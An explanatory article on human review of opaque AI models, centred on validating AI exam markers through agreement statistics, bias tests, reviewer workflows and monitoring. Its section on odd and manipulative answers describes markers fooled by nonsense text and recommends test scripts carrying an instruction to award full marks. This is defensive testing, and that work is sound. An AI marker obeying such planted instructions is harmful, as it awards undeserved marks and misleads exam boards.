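# Human review of AI outputs in education and engineering when the model cannot be explained

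## What can be checked when a model cannot be explained

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has produced before anyone relies on it. In education the output may be a mark for an exam essay or a comment on a student's draft. In engineering it may be a stress calculation, a part design or a piece of software. A reviewer can ask a colleague how they arrived at a result, but nobody can dependably explain how most current AI models produced a given output. These models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numerical weights. A training procedure fitted those weights to data, and no person wrote down the rule that leads from an essay to its mark.

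A black-box, or opaque, model is one whose inputs and outputs are visible to the people who rely on it, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. They can still run the model on cases with known answers, test a single output with a separate calculation, and track whether errors become more frequent over time. People disagree about how far such checks can replace an explanation, and part of the disagreement depends on why the model is opaque.

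### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Some models are opaque only because their owners keep them secret, and disclosure would make them understandable. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the tool's documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

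A model can also be opaque to one person and clear to another. A teacher may be unable to read a formula that any statistician would find simple, but can learn to read it through training or have a specialist colleague explain it.

Complexity is harder to deal with because even specialists cannot overcome it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the problem in computer simulations, where people cannot directly inspect most steps of the computation, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the same problem in machine learning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes between not knowing how the training data led to these particular weights and not knowing why this input led to this output. The second is the main problem for a reviewer of single outputs. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and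 Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that developers may retrain a model within weeks, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished examining it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a system without machine learning can be too complex for people to follow if it has thousands of intersecting rules, all written by hand.

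A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and writes its answers in prose. Commercial language models are often both secret and too complex to explain, and publishing their weights would help a reviewer very little.

### When a black box cannot be avoided

Anyone designing a review around an opaque model should first ask whether they need that model. Opacity is unavoidable if no interpretable model does the task well enough, or if the user has no access to the model and so can neither inspect nor replace it. The second condition holds for a teacher whose school has bought a marking service, but it may not hold for the authority that signed the contract, since it could have asked for something else.

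An interpretable model is one whose makers restricted its form so that people can follow it, for example to a short list of if-then rules. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models and not on black boxes with explanations attached. Her central claim is that interpretable models are often no less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities. She compares COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that has more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Having many factors also leaves more room for data errors, since if people filling in the survey mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error.

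Rudin worked on predicting failures of New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came when people interpreted the results, found faults and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessed it.

Rudin considers a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues restate the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer, and expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

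Some replies to Rudin rest on measurement. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four kinds of black-box model with an interpretable one that gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). Averaged over 13 real datasets, the black boxes scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900, a small but real loss. The comparison does not test part of Rudin's argument, because it used fixed datasets, and she expects interpretable models to gain their advantage when people read the results and repair the data.

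*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy, where interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. It also notes that some systems already in use are inaccessible, so they can only be explained after the fact. It acknowledges that few studies have tested the trade-off.

In education and engineering, whether an interpretable model is enough depends largely on the task. A water company that predicts pipe failures from a table of ages, materials and repairs should try an interpretable model first, and may well find that it does not need a black box. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from data of this kind, where each column is a meaningful quantity. Opacity is probably harder to avoid when the input is text, such as an essay or a written request for a simulation, but an organisation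 should try to avoid it before saying that it cannot.

### Why an explanation does not show how the model reached its answer

The common tools for explaining a black-box model are post-hoc explanations, in which a second procedure examines the model's inputs and outputs and reports which features seem to have driven a prediction. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while relying on different features. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the US arrest data she has worked with, so an explanation of a risk score might include race even though the score never used it.

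Selbæk and Hammer measured how much explanations convey by rebuilding each model's predictions from the explanation alone. Of the four methods they tested, the best was SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. After rescaling, it recovered about 82% of the variation in the models' predictions on unseen data. LIME, which fits a simple model around each individual case, recovered about 76%. Adding up separate contributions cannot show how features act jointly. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose to test whether common quality scores would detect it. Two of the scores, complexity and sparseness, rated the damaged version as better about two-thirds of the time.

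Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They argue that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how a system will behave, and that people already rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match the process behind their judgements. This is a fair defence of the usefulness of explanations, though whether they make reviewers more accurate has to be tested. It does not justify treating an explanation as a record of what the model did.

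Selbæk and Hammer worked with tables of data, not with language models that write out their reasoning. The difficulty with written reasoning is that it is more output from the same model. Suppose a model gives an essay 14 out of 20 and adds that the argument is well organised. That comment may be true even if the essay's length produced the mark. To find out whether length made the difference, a reviewer has to experiment, for instance by padding the essay with repetition and seeing whether the mark rises.

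A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it does not show how the model reached its answer. An engineer can check each step of a written derivation, and if the steps are valid and the premises are correct, the derivation supports the result.

### Trusting a process by its record

People rely on plenty of instruments whose workings they do not understand. Philosophers call the general position reliabilism: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. They listed four sources of evidence that a simulation deserves trust:

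- verification and validation, which ask whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether they are the right equations;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

Durán later extended the account to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). He considers a person justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that yields true outputs most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from methods, metrics and expert competence outside the algorithm, so nobody has to inspect its internal workings. In *Beyond Explainability* (2025), Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel conclude that regulators should require testing before and after deployment, especially where explanation is not feasible. They add that testing must not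 excuse opacity that developers could remove at reasonable cost.

A model that is right most of the time may still be unlikely to get a long run of outputs all correct. Suppose an AI marker has passed *n* independent tests without a failure, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that its next *m* outputs are all correct is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 100 faultless tests, the probability is 101/102, or about 99%, for the next output, but 101/201, or about one half, for the next 100. This calculation is a case of the textbook Beta-Binomial model, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses as a baseline for a more elaborate model. Both models assume that tasks are independent. Agentic work breaks that assumption because the model carries out a chain of linked steps with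 tools and memory.

A record also holds only for the conditions it came from. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that claims about a language model's reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use, because one person can get steady help from a highly ranked model while another meets frequent errors. Doboszewski and Elder describe a case from cosmology in which researchers trained a model to estimate the matter density of simulated universes from data on a single galaxy. The estimates came within about 10%, but models trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. An exam board should expect the same risk when it uses an AI marker on a new question or with a younger age group.

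Doboszewski and Elder think people can establish the reliability of an opaque method without knowing how it works internally. They ask for varied training data, continuous tracking of possible biases, and tests on problems that researchers have already studied by other means. They would trust machine learning in black hole imaging only where other methods supply independent checks, which do not rely on the output, method or tool being checked.

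*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that outside evidence may not be enough, because rigorous science also requires knowing the nature and source of a model's errors. There is generally no way to trace an error in a deep neural network to a faulty step, so researchers use what they know about their subject to filter and qualify the outputs. If that is right, the reliability of the whole process depends heavily on the knowledge of the people working with the model.

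### A tested library and a one-off output

Engineers have trusted numerical libraries, which are published collections of routines for standard calculations, for decades, though few of them read the source code. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026), who teaches computational physics, thinks that a simulation written by AI does not deserve the same trust, and that opacity has little to do with it. Millions of people have used the library, and their combined experience would have exposed any systematic error, whereas nobody else has run a simulation that an AI system has just written for one user. A faulty simulation also looks like a correct one, because the code still runs and the curves are smooth.

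A reliabilist can answer that the track record belongs to the AI system, which has millions of users of its own. But each user of an AI system tests a different program, whereas users of a library routine all test the same one. Together, the AI system's users learn how often such programs fail. An engineer can use that rate to judge how suspicious to be of a given program, but still has to find out whether that program is faulty.

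Engelhardt therefore holds that whoever asks for a simulation must check it every time, and that delegation is safe only where that person can still validate the result. He argues from teaching experience, without a controlled study, but the contrast between one object tested many times and many objects tested once does not depend on such a study.

Marking is in between. An AI marker applies one scheme to thousands of scripts, so an exam board can learn something about the rest by testing it on a sample. An AI-written report on a single student's project is much closer to Engelhardt's simulation.

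### Validation, review and monitoring

Model validation means testing how well a model performs on a defined task and population. An exam board might run an AI marker on 2,000 scripts that senior examiners have already marked, and compare the marks. An engineering firm might compare a neural network's predictions of stresses in steel brackets with load tests on brackets not in the training data. Both comparisons need a reference answer, which is the mark, value or result people use to judge whether an output is right. Reference answers can themselves be poor. Examiners disagree with one another, and Zhao warns that the people or models who judge a language model's outputs may be noisy or biased.

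In output review, a person checks one output before accepting it. A teacher reads an essay against the marking scheme and decides whether the model's proposed mark of 14 should stand. An engineer checks the units of the predicted stress in a bracket and estimates the value by hand from the load and the cross-section. Validation cannot replace this check where a single error matters, because an error rate across many outputs does not show whether this one is correct. A successful review supports only the mark or stress value that was checked and leaves the rest of the model's work untested.

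Monitoring continues validation after the model enters service. The exam board might have examiners re-mark a random sample of scripts daily during the marking season, without seeing the AI's marks, and check for drift whenever the supplier updates the model. The firm might compare the model's predictions with strain measurements from installed brackets, and withdraw the model if the errors exceed a limit set in advance.

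### Measuring the reviewer

Having a person review a model's outputs does not guarantee that errors get caught. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about military systems, note that the person may understand the system too little, be unable to monitor every relevant step, or be too slow to intervene. Reviewers' performance therefore needs to be measured as much as models' does, mainly with two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects.

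Neither a reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong marks rejected) nor the false-alarm rate (the share of correct marks rejected) is very informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If 50 of 1,000 AI marks are wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% rejects 40 wrong marks and lets 10 through, but also rejects 95 of the 950 correct marks. The share of errors falls from 5% to about 1.2% among the 865 marks that pass, while 95 of the 135 rejections are mistakes.

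Automation bias is one reason catch rates fall. It covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it, as when a teacher confirms a high mark for an essay that plainly answers a different question. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an engineer overlooks an overloaded joint because the checking software raised no warning.

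Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to move towards a value they have already seen. It can occur without AI, for example when a second examiner sees a colleague's mark. Suppose the AI proposes 14 for an essay, and the teacher, who would have given it 10 without seeing that mark, settles on 12. A study that counts every changed mark as a caught error will miss the anchoring and record a success, although the student still receives two marks more than the teacher would have given alone.

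## Testing an AI marker before its marks count

Many published tests of AI markers only compare the AI's marks with human ones. Before an exam board lets an AI marker affect anyone's result, it should test more than this. It should first decide what the mark should measure, then check how the marker performs across different groups of students, on strange answers, over repeated runs and after later changes to the model.

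### What the mark should measure

Assessment specialists call the knowledge or skill that an exam should measure its construct. In a history essay, the construct might be the ability to support an argument with evidence. Until the exam board decides whether the construct also includes spelling, nobody can say whether an AI marker that rewards good spelling is making a mistake.

The board then needs a validity argument, which is a structured case for using the marks in a particular way. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, describes a version with five claims that each need evidence:

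- the questions bring out the intended knowledge or skill;
- the marks reflect the quality of the answers;
- the marks show how the student would do on other questions from the syllabus;
- they also indicate wider competence in the subject;
- they are a sound basis for decisions, such as admission to further study.

An AI marker most directly affects the claim that marks reflect the quality of answers, but it can also undermine the other claims. If students discover that long sentences earn marks, they will practise writing them, and the essay question will no longer bring out their skill in historical argument.

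How much the board has to investigate depends on the kind of marker, and Williamson compares four kinds. A feature-based engine calculates a mark from text properties that its designers selected. The other three are neural networks: one trained from scratch on marked scripts, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on marked scripts, and a general language model given only a prompt, which may include the mark scheme.

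| | Feature-based engine | Network trained on marked scripts | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully follow how it produces a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marks depend on relevant features | Designers control this | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested |
| Same script always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
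| Its builders can list all the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| May have learned bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| May have learned bias from other data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A teacher who pastes an essay and a mark scheme into a chatbot is using a prompted language model. It is the easiest of the four kinds of AI marker to set up, because nobody has to collect marked scripts to train it, but the teacher knows very little about it in advance. With all four, only a test can show how reliable the marks are.

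### Choosing scripts and marking them blind

The sample scripts should resemble the work the AI marker will mark in use, with the same questions, age group, range of ability and mix of handwriting and typing. A random sample will contain few very weak or very strong scripts, so the board should add more of them and reduce their weight when it calculates overall error rates.

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They used 20% of the assignments to choose prompts and work out corrections, and the other 80% for the final test. This split was good practice, because a board that tries many prompts on one set of scripts and reports the best result on that same set will overstate how well the marker works. But by chance, all five third-class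 assignments from Cambridge landed in the final test, which left none for choosing the prompts.

A further difficulty in England is that exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out in advance, so no marked answers to a new question exist until students have sat the exam. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend checking an automated marker again on every exam but admit that the human marking this requires takes away much of the saving.

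At least two people should mark each sample script, without seeing each other's marks or the AI's. If only one person marks it, the board cannot tell how much of a disagreement is due to the AI and how much to that person's judgement. With two human marks, the board can check whether the AI agrees with an examiner about as well as examiners agree with each other.

Published figures are a poor substitute for this comparison. Corsi and colleagues cite research on UK psychology degree marking in which the correlation between two examiners' marks ranged from 0.47 in one compulsory unit to 0.93 in another. Almost any AI marker could look acceptable against some figure in that range. The assignments in their own study each had a single moderated mark, so they could not measure human agreement on the same work.

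When the two examiners disagree, a senior examiner can decide the reference answer, also without seeing the AI's mark. An agreed mark can still be wrong, but the AI has not influenced it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that *N* scripts each have a human reference mark *h* and an AI mark *a*. The two simplest statistics are:

Exact agreement = (number of scripts where *a* = *h*) / *N*

Mean signed difference = (sum of *a* − *h* over all scripts) / *N*

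Exact agreement counts a one-mark difference the same as a twenty-mark difference. The mean signed difference is positive if the AI is generous and negative if it is harsh, but it can be zero when large errors in both directions cancel out. The mean absolute error avoids this by dropping the minus signs before averaging.

High agreement can also be an accident of the results. If nearly everyone passes, two markers who hand out passes at random will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

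κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *P* is the observed share of agreements. *C* is the share expected by chance if each marker kept the same overall numbers of passes and fails but assigned them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Take an invented test on 100 scripts:

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
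| Human fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The markers agree on 84 + 2 = 86 scripts, so *P* is 0.86. By chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of the scripts and both fail 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, so *C* is 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.15. Despite the 86% agreement, the AI passed eight of the ten scripts that the human failed, and a program that passed every script would have agreed with the human on 90% of them.

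Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of passes and fails. If both markers had passed exactly half the scripts and still agreed on 86%, kappa would be 0.72. A board should publish the full table with kappa, and be careful when comparing kappas from exams with very different pass rates.

With more than two grades, the size of a disagreement matters too. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. Number the grades in order. For each pair of grades *i* and *j*, let *O* be the share of scripts that the human put in *i* and the AI in *j*, and let *E* be the share expected by chance, which is the human's share of grade *i* times the AI's share of grade *j*. Then, summing over all pairs:

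QWK = 1 − [sum of (*i* − *j*)² × *O*] / [sum of (*i* − *j*)² × *E*]

The same quantity can be rearranged as:

QWK = 2 × covariance / [human variance + AI variance + (mean signed difference)²]

The second form shows that QWK falls if the AI is generous or harsh overall, or if its marks have a different spread from the human marks. Neither affects the Pearson correlation. For example, if the AI's marks had the same average as the human marks and rose in an exact straight line with them, but had only half the spread, the correlation would be 1 and QWK would be 0.8.

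No single threshold for any of these statistics suits every exam. Guidelines from the US testing organisation ETS, which Williamson draws on, call for one that fits the exam's design and the use of its results. The board should set it before seeing the AI's marks, because it is easy to justify a lower one afterwards.

### Agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the university

Published agreement figures vary widely, with QWK ranging from 0.45 to 0.99 in Emirtekin's review of 49 studies, as summarised in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026). Corsi and colleagues investigated where such variation comes from by running the same models on work from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. In March 2026 they gave each assignment to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without any marked examples. The table gives results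 for a weighted average of the three models' marks on the 608 assignments in the final test.

| University | Assignments | QWK | Same degree class | Mean absolute error (marks out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.42 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.34 | 35% | 8.3 |

No model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (0.61) and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan (0.28). The mix of grades at each university accounts for only about 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest came from lower accuracy within the same degree classes. The study cannot show whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking caused the lower accuracy.

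The prompt also affected accuracy, more for some models than for others. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts, which varied the detail of the marking criteria, the information about how grades are usually distributed, and the procedure for arriving at a mark. Across these prompts, Gemini's typical error, measured so that large errors count more heavily, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. Supplying the university's full marking criteria made Gemini less accurate and helped none of the models. The best prompt also differed between universities, but this finding is less certain because it rests on as few as 27 assignments at Cambridge.

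Changing the prompt can improve one statistic and worsen another. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared a strict prompt with one that gave partial credit more generously, using about 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam. The generous prompt cut the average error in Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended's total scores from 12.66 marks to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Which prompt is better depends on whether the exam needs accurate marks or an accurate ranking. The correlations are rough because there were so few scripts.

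Corsi and colleagues' results are evidence against using a second AI model in place of a second examiner. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

The same research team wrote OpRaise's report for universities, *AI in University Assessment*. It uses the same 761 assignments, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds that they came from only 125 students, all volunteers. Results from volunteers in a single subject may not hold for a whole university, but they are still good evidence that an institution should not rely on a test done elsewhere. OpRaise recommends local testing for that reason.

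### Errors near grade boundaries

The AI marks in the Cambridge-led project bunched towards the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. Corsi and colleagues found little bias for work that people had marked between 60 and 64. On average, the models added 11.6 marks to work that people had marked below 50 and took 11.9 off first-class work, which starts at 70. That reduction would take an essay from 72 to about 60, the bottom of the next class.

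Some of this pattern may come from the human marks. An essay with an unusually high mark is more likely than most to have been marked generously, so even a flawless AI marker would tend to give it a lower mark. A second blind human mark on the same essays would show how much of the gap remains.

Cardiff University reports that William Kay and his co-authors saw the same bunching in a separate study of bioscience essays, where the AI and human marks for a single essay differed by as much as 40. The AI marks in that study were usually higher on average than the human ones, whereas in the psychology project they were lower. A board therefore cannot rely on a correction calculated for another course.

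Corrections worked out locally help only in part. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks to every mark from Claude, which reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. They then also stretched the marks to match the spread of the human marks. This raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.58, because stretching the marks also made the errors larger.

A smaller bias can also matter near a grade boundary, even when the AI's marks correlate closely with a teacher's. AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at a Saudi university, tested Claude Code, a tool that lets a Claude model carry out multi-step tasks on its own. It marked 60 handwritten exam papers, in a mix of Arabic and English, in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi also marked 20 of the papers for comparison. The two sets of total marks had a correlation of 0.97, but the AI's were on average 0.68 marks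 higher on a 20-mark paper. The mean absolute error was 0.85, so the upward errors added up to roughly nine times the downward ones.

Suppose 1,000 students sit such an exam, with whole marks only and a pass mark of 10, and the human marker would give 80 of them a mark of 9. The simplest way to get an average bias of 0.68 is for 68% of scripts to gain one mark and the rest none. About 54 of those 80 students would then pass when the human marker would have failed them. Taking a mark off everyone would not solve the problem, because if the human marker would give another 80 students exactly 10, the 26 or so whose AI marks were already right would now fail.

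AlGhamdi's sample is small, and he was the only human marker, so the figure of 0.68 may not apply to other exams. He concludes that the system can assist with objective and short questions but should not replace the teacher's judgement in borderline cases or on drawings, where it was least reliable.

Other AI markers may instead miss students who should pass. AlGhamdi's literature review describes Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk's study of 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students whom the AI passed had in fact passed, but the AI identified only about half of all the students who had passed. A board should therefore count wrong passes and wrong fails separately at each boundary.

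### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

Williamson holds that even close agreement with human marks leaves most of the validity argument unsupported. Part of the reasoning comes from a different author, D. M. Williamson, who listed four claims a board might make about automated marks: that they predict the mark a person would give, complement human marking by covering some aspects better, replicate it along with its faults, or improve on it. Agreement alone supports only the first claim, and a system can predict human marks from features unrelated to the construct. If good students write longer essays, a program that counts words will agree with examiners to some extent without measuring what they measure.

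The psychology study contains some evidence that this happens. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 properties of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Summary scores built from these properties, together with the university, accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. More complex sentences were associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable link to human marks. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the complex sentences caused the higher marks. A board could test this by rewriting some essays in simpler sentences, keeping the content the same, and having the AI mark them again.

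The quality of human marks also limits what agreement with them can show. If examiners reward neat phrasing over sound argument, an AI marker that agrees with them closely will do the same.

Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work. Williamson points out that with an opaque model, a board could not know without further investigation whether a mark reflected only the first half of an answer. The board can test for this too, for instance by putting serious errors into the second half and seeing whether the mark drops.

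Zerilli and colleagues, writing about automated decisions in general, think such demands are unfair because human reasoning is opaque too, much as Hatherley and colleagues argued for medicine. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that society uses procedures to catch people's errors and bias, rather than relying on individual minds alone. Exam boards do this by training markers together and monitoring their work. This seems a good reason to scrutinise AI markers too, but they could still earn trust, since a board can build procedures to check their work as well.

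As a compromise, Ferrara and Qunbar propose accepting AI marks that are at least as accurate as human ones, provided that people can explain a significant portion of the features behind the AI marks and those features are relevant. Nobody has yet settled how large that portion should be.

Williamson does not rule out AI marking, but she concludes that existing evidence does not justify it for high-stakes exams in general, and that each use needs evidence about its own students, questions and construct. She expects this evidence to be easier to provide where a board sets similar tasks to similar candidates year after year, as in English language tests, because the cost of the research is then spread over many exams. As of January 2026, Ofqual's rules did not allow AI to be the sole marker.

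### Testing for unfairness between groups

An AI marker can be accurate on average and still treat some students worse than others. Williamson describes a study in which Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to mark essays and to guess the writers' race or ethnicity. The gap between AI and human marks varied across the predicted groups, and the model was better at guessing ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. The researchers could not determine which aspects of the writing were responsible.

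Johnson and Zhang suggest two comparisons. The simpler is the mean signed difference for each group. The other compares students from different groups whose work deserves the same mark, as estimated from the human marking. Both are needed because an AI that bunches marks towards the middle can appear to favour a group with more weak scripts. That group will gain marks on average even when the AI treats equally good work identically.

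An AI marker's bias is hard to measure for small groups. If the differences between AI and human marks have a standard deviation of 8, a board with 50 scripts from a group can estimate the average bias only to within about 2.2 marks either way, at 95% confidence. Finding no significant difference in that sample therefore does not show that the marker is fair. Estimating the bias to within half a mark would take nearly 1,000 scripts.

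### Odd and manipulative answers

Ordinary scripts reveal little about how an AI marker handles unusual ones, so testers have to write some. Lottridge and colleagues, whose work Williamson cites, found that markers based on the language model BERT were easier to fool than an older feature-based engine. The BERT markers gave undeservedly high marks to answers with shuffled words, nonsense written in complex language and essays on the wrong topic. AlGhamdi's review mentions that an early version of ChatGPT wrongly accepted answers to a related but different question. Both findings concern older models, so a board should repeat such tests on the model it plans to use.

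Besides padding an essay with repetition, testers can make other single changes to a script with a known mark. Adding impressive but empty phrases should not raise the mark, and reversing a key conclusion should lower it. A correct answer in plain or unconventional language should keep its marks, because penalising everything unusual to block tricks would be unfair to students who write original answers. Testers should also include a script containing an instruction to award full marks, as some students will try this.

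An answer style that no student used during the trial may become common once teachers work out what the AI rewards, so the board should keep adding new examples from live exams.

### Repeat runs and later changes

An AI marker may give the same script different marks on different occasions. To measure this, the board can run a set of scripts several times under identical settings and count how many change grade. Corsi and colleagues ran 165 assignments five times each. The marks were very stable overall, but with the least stable model about 13% of the assignments changed degree class. If an appeal led to a fresh run, some of those students would get a different result for the same assignment.

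Consistent marks don't show that an AI marker is accurate. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that the models in the bioscience study gave fairly similar marks when they re-marked an essay with the same prompt, but those marks matched human marks poorly.

A test result applies only to the version the board tested. Suppliers can change a model without notice, and the experiments with prompts show that rewording a few instructions may also shift the marks. The board should record the exact model version, prompt, mark scheme and settings, and test again whenever any of them changes. It can retest with a confidential set of scripts and reference marks, withheld from the supplier so that they cannot end up in the training data.

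A test of an updated AI marker should compare the old and new marks script by script. Suppose an update leaves the mean signed difference at zero on 400 scripts, but 30 of them change grade. Examiners should then check whether those 30 changes are improvements before the new version marks any real exams.

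## Human review inside AI-assisted marking

An AI marker that has passed its tests will still get some marks wrong, and whether anyone notices depends on how people take part in the marking. The table compares four ways of involving them. Its last column is based on how much of each script people have to read, compared with one examiner marking everything.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Errors a person can catch | Human time saved |
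|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, teacher approves | The script with the AI's mark and comments | Any error in principle, but the AI's mark may sway the teacher | At most some writing time, if the teacher reads every script properly |
| Person and AI mark blind, third person settles differences | First marker: the script only. Third person: the script and both marks | Errors that put the two marks far apart | None, though it saves nearly one reading per script where two people used to mark |
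| AI checks human marks | Examiner: the script only. Senior examiner: cases where the AI's mark differs | Slips, and unusually harsh or generous examiners | None in the marking itself, perhaps some in senior examiners' checks |
| AI marks, people watch the statistics | Averages and distributions, but no scripts | Errors that shift the results of many students | Almost all marking time |

In every case, Williamson wants the board to make clear who is accountable for the final mark and exactly what each reviewer has to do.

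### A teacher approves the AI's draft

The AI uses the script and the mark scheme to propose a mark with comments. The teacher reads the script, corrects the proposal where necessary and sends it to the student. The teacher has the whole script and so could catch any error, but anchoring can pull their judgement towards the AI's mark. Williamson expects no efficiency gain if a person reviews every mark, but she thinks the arrangement would be useful for research because the corrections provide data on how the AI performs.

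Suppose a teacher needs eight minutes to read an essay and four to write comments. An AI draft can save at most four minutes, minus the time spent checking and editing it. To save more, the teacher has to read less of the essay, and reading it is how they catch errors in the draft.

UK colleges and universities ran into this problem in a year-long pilot launched in 2025 by Jisc, which supports them with digital technology. Some used education tools (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic), while others set up assistants in ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Jisc set few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* warns that the AI's feedback may influence educators without their noticing, and that they may only glance at the work and the feedback before clicking "next".

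Jisc does not put this down to carelessness alone, because participants were using AI to reduce their workload and so expected to be able to trust its output to some extent. If reviewing the output takes a lot of effort, they can reasonably ask why they are using AI. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that AI marking may not save academics time in the long run. Jisc's Tom Moule told the magazine that the benefit may instead be richer and more timely feedback for the same effort. These early findings come from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They show what participants found difficult, but not how many errors they missed or how much time they saved.

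Jisc considers "dual marking" one successful approach. The teacher makes notes on the work before seeing the AI's feedback, then comments on the AI's first draft, and the AI uses both to write a second draft. The notes cover the overall quality of the work and a few standout features, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. The notes give the teacher something to compare the AI's draft with, but an error on a criterion they do not mention could easily get through, because the AI does much of the work on the criteria. Such an error matters less in comments on a practice essay than in a final mark, and Jisc considers AI feedback most effective for helping students improve.

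Graide looks for similarities between a student's work and earlier work by other students, without using a language model, and suggests the comments the educator made on that earlier work. The educator has the narrower task of checking whether the suggestions reflect their previous judgements, but the suggestions may repeat any mistakes in those judgements.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

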